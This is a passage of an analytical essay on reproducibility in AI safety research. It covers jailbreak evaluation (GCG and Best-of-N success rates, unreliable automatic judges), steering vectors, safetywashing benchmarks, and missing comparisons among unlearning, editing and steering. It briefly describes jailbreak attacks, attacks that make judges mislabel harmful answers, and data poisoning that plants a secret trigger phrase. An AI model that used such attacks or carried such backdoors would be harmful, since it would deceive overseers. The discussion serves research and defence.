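Small differences in software can also change results. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a prompt, on 100 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B. They varied details such as the template that formats a conversation and the precision of the model's weights. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across settings that a careful researcher might choose, though chance could explain some of the smaller differences. It fell to 47% without the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers place before a conversation. In another test, on Llama 2, failing to account for one invisible space at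 the start of the model's reply reduced GCG's success rate from 91% to 63%.

Most teams use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, because human judges cost too much. Beyer and colleagues gave two popular judges the same 5,269,564 answers, which came from 25 models under ten attacks. The two judges produced attack success rates that differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. The gap varied between attacks and between models, so changing the judge could change which attack or model ranked higher.

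The team also re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's researchers had reported that reasoning models such as o1 were both harder to misuse and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

| Test | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests, automatic judge (313 prompts) | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| Resisting harmful requests, human judges | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
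| Answering harmless requests (250 prompts) | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |

The automatic judge found a clear difference between the two models' resistance to harmful requests, but the human judges did not. The automatic judge had underestimated both models' resistance, and Claude's by more. Beyer and colleagues estimated some of these numbers from a figure. Their test also treats the two models' results as independent although both models answered the same prompts, so a paired test might have detected a smaller difference. Beyer and colleagues accept that OpenAI's larger internal datasets supported its conclusion, so the weakness is in the public tests that outsiders would use to check that conclusion.

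*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human ratings of 6,642 answers from four open models. When half of the answers were harmful, the judges were right less than 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Leo Schwinn worked on both this study and the one by Beyer and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

The result partly reflects how the team chose the answers. To save money, it had people label only answers that a fifth judge had already classified as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the four judges would probably do better on an ordinary mix of answers. But the fifth judge was itself often wrong. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (about 22%) as harmful.

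Such false alarms favour attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers ($q = 1\%$), the chance of at least one false flag is 63% after 100 attempts, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Best-of-N, an attack that keeps making small changes to a prompt, can use up to 10,000 attempts. In one comparison of attacks, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people also considered harmful.

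That correction can only lower a score, because the team did not look for harmful answers that the judge had missed. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) shows that judges also miss harmful answers. When the style of a model's output was changed, the share of harmful answers that a judge missed rose by up to 0.24. Some attacks on a judge made it classify every harmful answer as safe. Automatic judges can therefore make a model look more or less safe than it is.

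A small or noisy test can be good enough for some purposes. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning has often made progress with flawed measures, and they cite a study in which 50 prompts were enough to show that attacks adapted to each model nearly always succeeded. But the success rates of rival methods often differ by only a few points, and 50 prompts are too few to detect a difference that small.

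### Steering vectors that work on average

Researchers have gone back to steering, an established method, and found where it fails. Braun (2025) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on many behaviours in 2024. The effect varied widely between inputs, and on some it was the opposite of what was intended. Some behaviours hardly responded, and vectors often transferred poorly when the prompts changed.

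An average can hide the inputs on which a steering vector has the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose a vector makes the intended answer 30 percentage points more likely on seven of ten questions and 20 points less likely on the other three. The average gain is 15 points, yet steering makes the model worse on 30% of the questions. Another team could reproduce the average exactly and still be unable to rely on the vector for any particular input.

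Braun investigated the cause using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality. He chose this setting because Tan and colleagues had found that steering worked well on some of these sets and badly on others. The method was CAA, one of those tested in SteeringSafety. For each of $n$ pairs of training examples, let $d_i$ be the difference between the activations with and without the behaviour. The steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences, and the agreement among the pairs is

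$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(d_i, v)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If two pairs have differences $(1, 0.2)$ and $(1, -0.2)$, their average is $(1, 0)$ and their agreement, the cosine between each difference and the average, is 0.98. The differences $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have the same average, but an agreement of only 0.32. Both sets therefore give the same steering vector, although it describes the second set badly.

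Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement and for those where activations with and without the behaviour lay further apart along the steering direction. Braun tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever prompts Braun used. Better prompts alone are therefore unlikely to make steering reliable.

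Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple to represent some behaviours. The two measurements fit that explanation, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one 2023 model, and answering a two-option question is easier than writing free text. The measurements give researchers a quick check before steering, and they show how two teams could honestly reach different conclusions about steering if each tested only a few behaviours.

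### Whether safety benchmarks measure capability

A safety score can also be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The title refers to presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 24 base models and 22 chat models on capability benchmarks such as MMLU, and standardised them in a table $A$ with one row per model. The capability scores are

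$$s = A v$$

where $v$ gives most weight to the benchmarks that best capture the differences shared across all of them. This one number accounted for 71% to 72% of the variation in the models' results. The team then calculated how closely the ranking by $s$ matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. In the table, which covers chat models, a positive correlation means that more capable models had safer scores.

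| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 0.80 |
| MACHIAVELLI, power | Avoiding power-seeking | 0.46 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, cybercrime | Refusing harmful requests | −0.07 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.73 |
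| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.87 |

In the LessWrong forum summary *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) say that around half of the benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. They want safety researchers to focus on problems that larger models will not solve by themselves. They accept that the other benchmarks still help track risks, and a high correlation does not guarantee that greater capability will completely solve a problem.

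One reader objected that the correlations describe the history of AI development more than they describe the benchmarks. Newer models are usually more capable, and they have also had more safety training. If developers began to remove hazardous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's negative correlation could turn positive without any change to the test. A researcher could also lower a correlation by choosing different models. The author adamk agreed that the correlations do not show causation and may not last, but defended them as a starting point and said they are best calculated among models trained in similar ways.

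A second reader pointed out that a benchmark can rank models exactly in order of capability even when their scores hardly differ. No developer could present such a small gain as a safety advance. The author mostly agreed that the variation in scores matters too.

Later evidence supports the objection about the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined safety benchmarks for AI agents. The correlation between capability and misaligned behaviour was −0.45 among the first 21 models, so more capable models tended to behave better. Among 19 newer models it was 0.07, and among all 40 it was −0.16. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety depending on which organisation made them.

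The concern that safety benchmarks measure general capability still applies to some tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Tests of excessive refusal did not behave like capability tests, so the concern does not apply to safety benchmarks in general.

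### Safety research beside the rest of machine learning

No study here gives a replication rate for safety papers, but there are reasons to expect trouble with rerunning their experiments. According to *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026), reproducibility usually means that an independent team can obtain the reported results with the original code and data. Often the original team has not released them. In Solanke's catalogue, 137 of the 195 benchmarks have code repositories that count as stale, though old code may still run. Beyer and colleagues note that many papers do not document which prompts were selected.

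Other fields do not set a high standard for reproducibility. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) tested 100 packages of code and data from published papers. Of these, 64 ran at least partly, but only 14 reproduced the original results. The studies of recommender systems described earlier could reproduce fewer than half of the deep learning papers they examined.

Desai and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they analysed safety and capability benchmarks in the same way. Benchmarks meant to measure the same capability usually ranked models similarly, but benchmarks meant to measure the same aspect of safety often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between benchmarks were frequently near or below zero.

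The team also tested whether one hidden trait could predict a model's answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate traits. Separate traits improved the AUC by 0.012 for benchmark pairs presented as tests of the same capability and by 0.032 for pairs presented as tests of the same aspect of safety. The difference is small, but the main findings held for both older and newer models.

"Bias" may cover several things that need not rise and fall together, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that safety researchers build worse benchmarks. Capability benchmarks also have a problem, because tests of "knowledge" and "reasoning" ranked models so similarly that they may all measure the same general ability, despite their different names.

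Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those that shared a scoring format tended to produce more similar rankings than those that shared a subject. Rankings differed most between tests that used a language model as judge and tests that did not. Two refusal papers that score their answers differently may therefore disagree even if both experiments are sound.

The evidence is strongest that sound results in safety research often can't be compared with each other. There is also good evidence that some results, such as those for steering vectors and automatic judges, do not carry over to new conditions. It is not known whether other teams succeed less often at rerunning safety experiments than other machine learning experiments. Two reviews have each examined about 200 safety benchmarks, so the long list of faults partly reflects how closely critics have looked. In AI agent research,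 several of the most cited benchmarks needed substantial correction after independent checks, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) similarly treats these corrections as a sign that the field is maturing.

To find out whether safety papers replicate less often than other machine learning papers, someone would have to apply the same replication procedure to a random sample of safety papers and a matching sample from elsewhere in the field. AI agents could do much of this work. In *ReproBridge* (2026), four models each reproduced more than 90% of results on average when given carefully prepared code packages. Preparing those packages takes extra work, however, and an agent's failure would not prove a paper wrong. The system in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) failed to reproduce several results its developers were confident were sound.

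## Why the comparisons are not made

Researchers could have run most of the missing comparisons earlier than they did. Six explanations might account for the delay. Researchers may claim different things for each method. Each field may inherit its own benchmarks and code. Comparisons may cost too much or need access that researchers lack. Journals and conferences may reward papers for beating methods their readers already know. Researchers may miss related work because it uses different terms. Finally, separate groups may explore more ideas than one large group would, which would make the separation partly useful.

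The table applies three quick tests to six of the gaps. If different aims, high cost or different names explained all the gaps, that column would have the same entry in every row.

| Missing comparison | Same practical aim? | Affordable for most research groups? | Same name for the field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge editors and unlearning methods | Only for loose unlearning | Yes | No |
| Steering and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, on small models | No |
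| Data filtering and circuit breaking | Yes | No | No |
| Metric learning and face recognition methods | Yes | Yes | No |
| ConfidNet, DeepGamblers, and DeVries and Taylor's method | Yes | Yes | No |
| UNDIAL and other unlearning methods on the usual benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cost was a serious obstacle in only one row, and the aims differed in only one. Different names could explain five of the six rows, but they can't explain why nobody had run UNDIAL on its own field's benchmarks. However, the table includes only comparisons that someone eventually ran. People are unlikely to run comparisons that are very expensive or that make no sense because the aims differ, so cost and different aims probably matter more than these rows suggest.

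It is also unclear how common some of the gaps are. Li and colleagues write that most technical papers on unlearning leave out editing methods, but they cite three examples and give no count. OpenUnlearning and *Distinguishable Deletion* also leave them out. Five examples are still too few to show what most papers do, and one 2026 survey describes editing methods as common baselines.

### Different promises

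Researchers may have little reason to compare a method that deletes a person's data with one that makes a model change the subject, because the two serve different purposes. If this explains the missing comparisons, methods with the same aim should regularly be tested against each other, and papers that leave out a rival method should give the difference in aims as the reason.

The cases mostly go against both expectations. Ordinary fine-tuning and specialised editors install the same new facts, but for a long time editing researchers ran fine-tuning so badly that the comparison was almost worthless. Turner and colleagues said they left fine-tuning out of their steering paper because they wanted to consider lighter interventions. They did not argue that fine-tuning had a different aim.

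Differences in aim also do not explain which methods researchers compare. Yoon and colleagues divide what language model researchers call unlearning into strict deletion and five other kinds of work: making certain outputs less likely, scrambling internal representations, editing facts, training refusals, and controlling the output while the model runs. Researchers do compare several of these with each other, as Jin and colleagues did in RWKU, because they are all called unlearning. Researchers often did not compare methods from different fields, even when the methods shared an aim.

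### Inherited benchmarks and code

A new researcher usually starts from a benchmark the field already uses and the baselines its creators coded. If this habit keeps fields apart, we would expect researchers to work mostly with their own field's data and to keep using the same baselines.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how datasets move around machine learning. They used Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to datasets and tasks, and studied 133 communities, each working on one broad task, mainly between 2015 and 2020. For each community they calculated

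$$\text{borrowed share} = \frac{B}{B + O}$$

where $B$ is the number of papers using datasets made for other tasks and $O$ is the number using datasets made for the community's own task. With 30 papers of the first kind and 70 of the second, the borrowed share is 30%. They also calculated what share of the different datasets in use came from within the community. The table gives the median community in each group.

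| Communities | Use of borrowed datasets (%) | Datasets created for the community's own task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.8 | 62.5 |
| Computer vision | 71.9 | 53.3 |
| General methods | 74.1 | 52.6 |
| Natural language processing | 27.4 | 76.0 |

As this explanation implies, language researchers kept mostly to their own data. The same habit seems to have continued in language model unlearning, where researchers built the TOFU, MUSE, RWKU and WMDP benchmarks in 2024 alone. Li and colleagues and Hossain and Kagal both relied on the four baseline methods that came with TOFU. Two of these, gradient ascent and gradient difference, come from work on image classifiers, according to Li and colleagues. Researchers designed them for models that have to choose a label, then applied them to language models, which can also output "I don't know".

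In computer vision, by contrast, communities borrowed most of their data, but metric learning researchers still overlooked methods from face recognition, and researchers in the four fields that try to catch a classifier's mistakes didn't test their methods against each other's. Using the same images evidently doesn't lead researchers to compare their methods with the same baselines. A shared dataset can make a comparison easier once somebody wants to make one, as WMDP's questions did for filtering and circuit breaking.

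The study counts datasets rather than methods, and it ends before most work on unlearning or steering language models began. Koch and colleagues also do not treat borrowing datasets as good in itself, since a borrowed dataset may fit the new problem badly. Only 7.49% of image generation papers used datasets made for that task.

Their figures on concentration may be more relevant to baselines. They measured how unevenly each community used its datasets with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all datasets get equal use and 1 when a single dataset gets all of it. The median rose to 0.60 in 2020, although the rise was weaker in language research. Across machine learning, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. A popular benchmark can therefore influence hundreds of later experiments. If TOFU had included one knowledge editor among its baselines,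 later papers would probably have copied that too.

### Cost and access to weights

Prompting is the easiest method to compare with steering, since it needs only a sentence or two of text. If effort were the main obstacle, steering papers would have included prompting from the start and left out fine-tuning. Ostermann and colleagues' review partly supports this, because it describes steering papers as comparing their methods with each other or with prompting, and much less with fine-tuning. But the review was published in 2026, after AxBench had made prompting hard to ignore, so it is weak evidence about the earliest steering papers.

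Li and colleagues note that editing methods have a reputation for being light and efficient, yet the unlearning papers they cite left them out. Including them would have taken little computing time. AlphaEdit took 12 seconds per fact in Yang and colleagues' measurements and about 22 seconds in Luo and colleagues', so editing 40 facts would take between eight and 15 minutes.

Tuning multiplies that, but not by enough to explain the omission. Dorna and colleagues ran each of eight unlearning methods 27 times on TOFU. A ninth method from another field would have added 27 runs to the existing 216, an increase of one eighth. The researchers' own time may be the larger obstacle, because someone has to get unfamiliar code working and learn which settings matter. If so, comparisons between fields should become more common as language models take over more of this work. Ellington and colleagues, for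 example, had a language model write baselines.

Cost explains some of the missing comparisons. Testing data filtering properly requires pretraining a model, and few groups can afford to do that at a useful size. Strict unlearning is also expensive to test, because the result has to be compared with a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may lack the computing power, the original training code or good records of where the data came from, but they argue that the expense of a test doesn't change what a paper has claimed.

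Lack of access explains less, because nearly all the experiments in these fields use open models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral. A researcher who can unlearn facts from Llama can also edit it, steer it or prompt it. Outsiders can't do the same with a closed model, because steering requires the model's activations, and most editing and unlearning methods require its weights.

### What journals and conferences reward

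According to Koch and colleagues, government funders brought benchmarks into machine learning to judge what their grants had achieved. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how early AI researchers split into groups with competing theories of machine intelligence and no agreed way to choose between them. Disappointed funders withdrew in the 1980s, and the US government then introduced shared tasks on which every group could be scored.

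Koch and Peterson contrast two ways of judging research. In what they call organic evaluation, peers weigh several qualities, such as novelty, robustness and cost, and decide over the years whether an idea is worth using. Formal evaluation reduces the judgement to one or a few numbers and gives an answer at once, but it needs a central body to choose the task. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that DARPA, the American defence research agency, had the money and authority to do this. It could set tasks for the researchers it funded. No one seems to have similar authority over unlearning, editing and steering together, and researchers in these fields can each choose their own benchmark.

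Machine learning researchers still expect a new method to beat the best known score on a relevant benchmark, a norm that Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing a phrase, call the field's "iron rule". The rule leaves open who decides what is relevant. In practice, reviewers who know a field's usual competing methods will ask for comparisons with those, and authors have little reason to add an unfamiliar method that might outperform their own.

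Richard Whitley's sociological theory of scientific fields, summarised in *Life Science Research and Drug Discovery* (den Besten, Thomas and Schroeder, 2009), helps to explain why this arrangement is stable. Whitley compares fields by how much their researchers depend on each other and how uncertain their work is. Dependence is functional when researchers need their peers' results or procedures, and strategic when they have to convince those peers that their work matters. Particle physicists depend heavily on each other and largely agree on their problems and techniques, while British sociologists depend on each other much less and face more uncertainty. Whitley argued that growing budgets had made biomedical researchers less strategically dependent on each other.

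An unlearning researcher has to convince other unlearning researchers, who review the papers, but rarely needs the approval of anyone who works on steering. Similarly, in Whitley's account, as described in *How Do Academic Elites March Through Departments?*, specialities become more independent when a discipline widely accepts one way of framing its problems. Machine learning has such agreement in the iron rule, so researchers in one speciality can choose a benchmark and keep working without consulting those in neighbouring ones.

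Whitley's categories fit less well on the functional side, because these fields often borrow each other's procedures. Li, Pan and colleagues built their unlearning method CUT on an idea from steering, and Lin and colleagues turned knowledge editing into an unlearning method. Yoon and colleagues describe another unlearning method, LUNAR, which redirects a model's activations towards those it has when it can't answer. Researchers can borrow a neighbour's technique without asking whether the neighbour's own method works better. Den Besten and colleagues also struggled to fit their case, a Swiss computing project for biologists, into Whitley's scheme.

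Some evidence suggests that the rewards of publishing affect which comparisons researchers make. Lin and colleagues added the newer unlearning baseline NPO only during peer review, and most of their method's advantage on RWKU disappeared against it. In a 2026 opinion paper, *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez argues, without measurements, that reviewers treat scale and complexity as signs of depth, which works against simple baselines and small groups. The Swiss biologists similarly complained that making shared tools work earned them little scientific recognition. People who maintain software for comparing methods may face the same problem.

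Conferences do accept comparisons. AAAI published Li and colleagues' test of editors as unlearning methods, and ICLR published KnowledgeSmith. Wu and colleagues reported in AxBench that their own new steering method scored well below prompting. The problem can also arise without publication rewards. Until mid-2023, interpretability researchers in the AI safety community mostly shared their work on blogs and forums, where no reviewers demanded a top score, and Casper still found that they neglected older methods.

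### Different words for related work

Researchers can't easily find a rival method if they don't know what its inventors call it. If vocabulary is the main barrier, researchers should seldom know about rival methods that go by another name, and they should start making comparisons soon after someone translates the terms.

Den Besten and colleagues describe this problem among biologists. Many small groups had built separate databases, using different words for their contents and sometimes the same word for different contents. Both problems occur in research on language models. Li and colleagues give the same two sets of results two pairs of labels, "reliability" and "locality" for editing researchers and "forget set" and "retain set" for unlearning researchers. Researchers also use the word "unlearning" for several different goals.

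Different terminology may have kept many researchers from seeing the connection between knowledge editing and unlearning, but some who saw it still did not compare the methods. Li and colleagues cite three earlier works that had discussed the connection. A 2023 survey had defined knowledge editing to include removing private information.

Citation counts could show how much the fields know about each other. *A bird's-eye view of scientific trading* (2012) calculated such counts for 221 fields of science in 2009. On average, about 23% of a field's citations went to its own work. Most fields cited themselves more than any other single field, but usually cited all other fields combined more than themselves. The paper's categories, such as law, nursing and ophthalmology, are too broad to separate unlearning from editing. A finer count still wouldn't show whether fields test each other's methods,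 because a paper can cite a rival method without running it.

The historian of physics Peter Galison studied how groups cooperate without a common language. He argued that two groups can agree on rules for exchanging something even if it means different things to each of them, as traders from different cultures do. They may develop a simplified contact language, which can grow into a full one. During the Second World War, physicists and radio engineers developing radar combined the physicists' concepts with the engineers' methods for designing circuits. By the end of the war, this combination had become a separate field, microwave physics.

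Li and colleagues' "I don't know" works a little like such a rule of exchange. Editing researchers can treat it as a new answer, unlearning researchers can treat it as the absence of one, and both can run the same experiment. Beyond that, Galison's idea fits poorly. The physicists and engineers needed each other to build radar, but unlearning researchers can finish a paper without editing researchers. These fields also share models, programming tools and most of their mathematics. One critic of Galison has argued that groups with so much in common can hardly differ as much as separate cultures do.

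### Separate groups and new ideas

Constant comparison can also do harm. Koch and Peterson think benchmarks helped AI advance quickly but left it with a "monoculture", a field devoted to ever-larger deep learning models. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large models were especially good at, and how researchers then relied even more on scores because they could not easily see how those models worked. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) recounts how several other approaches, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly after about 2014. It also quotes Koch and Peterson's view that, when only a top score earns prestige, the safest choice is to improve proven methods in small steps.

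How methods rank also depends on when researchers compare them. Koch and Peterson argue that deep learning won because it benefited most from large datasets and faster computers, not because of any major intellectual advance. A comparison before those resources existed could have led researchers to abandon deep learning.

If separate groups preserve useful variety, their methods should differ enough to complement each other, and some do. In *Deep Ignorance*, circuit breaking covered a weakness of data filtering. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt and a steering vector together improved obedience more than either did alone. Shin and Kim improved the simple softmax score using part of a method that had performed worse. Researchers who had adopted only the winner of each comparison might have missed all three combinations.

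Fields that work separately can also produce several versions of one idea. Jaeger and colleagues considered ConfidNet, DeepGamblers, and DeVries and Taylor's method technically very similar, although they came from three different fields. Thorkelson recounts in *Academography and Disciplinary Ethnocentrism* that the psychologist Donald Campbell warned about this in 1969, blaming loyalty to disciplines for "a redundant piling up of highly similar specialties leaving interdisciplinary gaps".

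The first half of Campbell's complaint fits these cases better than the second. A request to remove a date of birth could fall within the scope of unlearning, editing, steering or safety fine-tuning, so there is no gap between the fields there. They lack a comparison of their existing methods. Campbell was also writing about whole disciplines, while most of these researchers belong to the same one and publish at the same conferences.

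Campbell's remedy fits well, however. According to Hodgson's *Donald T. Campbell on the institutions of scientific knowledge* (2022), Campbell valued boundaries between fields because they let people specialise. He favoured narrow specialities that cross those boundaries, rather than having everyone study everything. Li and colleagues, who together had experience of both editing and unlearning, were close to this.

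The value of exploration justifies separate fields better than it explains missing baselines. No researcher seems to have left out a rival method in order to protect the variety of ideas in machine learning. A group can also develop an idea on its own for several years and still test it against outside methods before anyone relies on it.

### Comparisons that should not be made

Some rankings would mislead people even if researchers ran every method perfectly. A low rate of giving the old answer, for example, can be a success for suppression and a failure for strict unlearning. Yoon and colleagues give a common version of the strict guarantee, which comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data. Let $u(S)$ be the probability that the unlearned model's behaviour falls within some set of outcomes $S$, and $r(S)$ the same probability for the retrained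 reference. Whatever set someone picks, two conditions must hold:

$$u(S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, r(S) + \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, u(S) + \delta$$

The numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ limit how much the unlearned model may differ from the retrained reference. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and the retrained reference gives a woman's date of birth in 2% of its replies, by guessing or from documents that remained in the training data. The first condition then allows the unlearned model to give the date in at most 3.2% of replies, and the second requires it to give the date in at least 0.9%. A model that never gives the date would come first in a ranking of suppression methods, but it breaks the guarantee.

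Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may not be what anybody wants in a product, since it may still guess or repeat the date. If the woman prefers a polite refusal, suppression is the right goal. A single list could not serve both her and a regulator who wants proof that the company removed the influence of her data.

Methods also differ in who can apply them and who can undo them.

| Method | What the person applying it needs | How someone with the model's files could get around it |
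|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Only the ability to send text | Leave out the instruction |
| Activation steering | The model's activations | Leave out the vector |
| Editing with GRACE or WISE | The model's files | Remove the added part |
| Editing with ROME, most unlearning, safety fine-tuning | The model's weights | Train the model further |
| Data filtering | The training data, before pretraining | Teach the model the missing knowledge |

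A hospital that uses a closed model through a website can choose only the first of these methods. A company about to publish its weights can't rely on the methods in the first three rows, because users can remove them. An average over all five rows would not help either of them choose, nor would a higher score for a method they can't use.

A ranking could also change what researchers try to build. Yoon and colleagues describe how this happens within unlearning. A benchmark that counts missing answers as success favours methods designed to block answers, and "better unlearning" gradually comes to mean more reliable blocking. A shared leaderboard for all four fields could put the same pressure on researchers who want to remove the influence of data, which is harder to measure, and create a smaller version of the monoculture Koch and Peterson describe.

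Other experiments are not meant to compare methods. Diaz-Rodriguez wants researchers to start from an idea, work out what pattern it would produce in a real model, and design an experiment to look for that pattern. The 2024 work on refusal fits this description, because removing a single direction tests a claim about the model even if fine-tuning would stop the refusals more easily.

These objections rule out a single ranking but still allow joint experiments. An evaluator can first exclude the methods that a user can't apply or that lack a guarantee the user needs, then compare the rest on the same outcome. Data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data, would suit such a comparison. The examples might teach a model to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears. Yoon and colleagues cite a study that tested whether unlearning methods could remove the influence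 of such examples and found that the methods often failed. An editor, a steering vector or further safety training could be tested the same way, because in every case the developer wants the secret phrase to stop working. If the developer also has to show that the model matches one trained without the poisoned data, they would need a second test against a retrained reference, and most of those methods were never designed to pass it.
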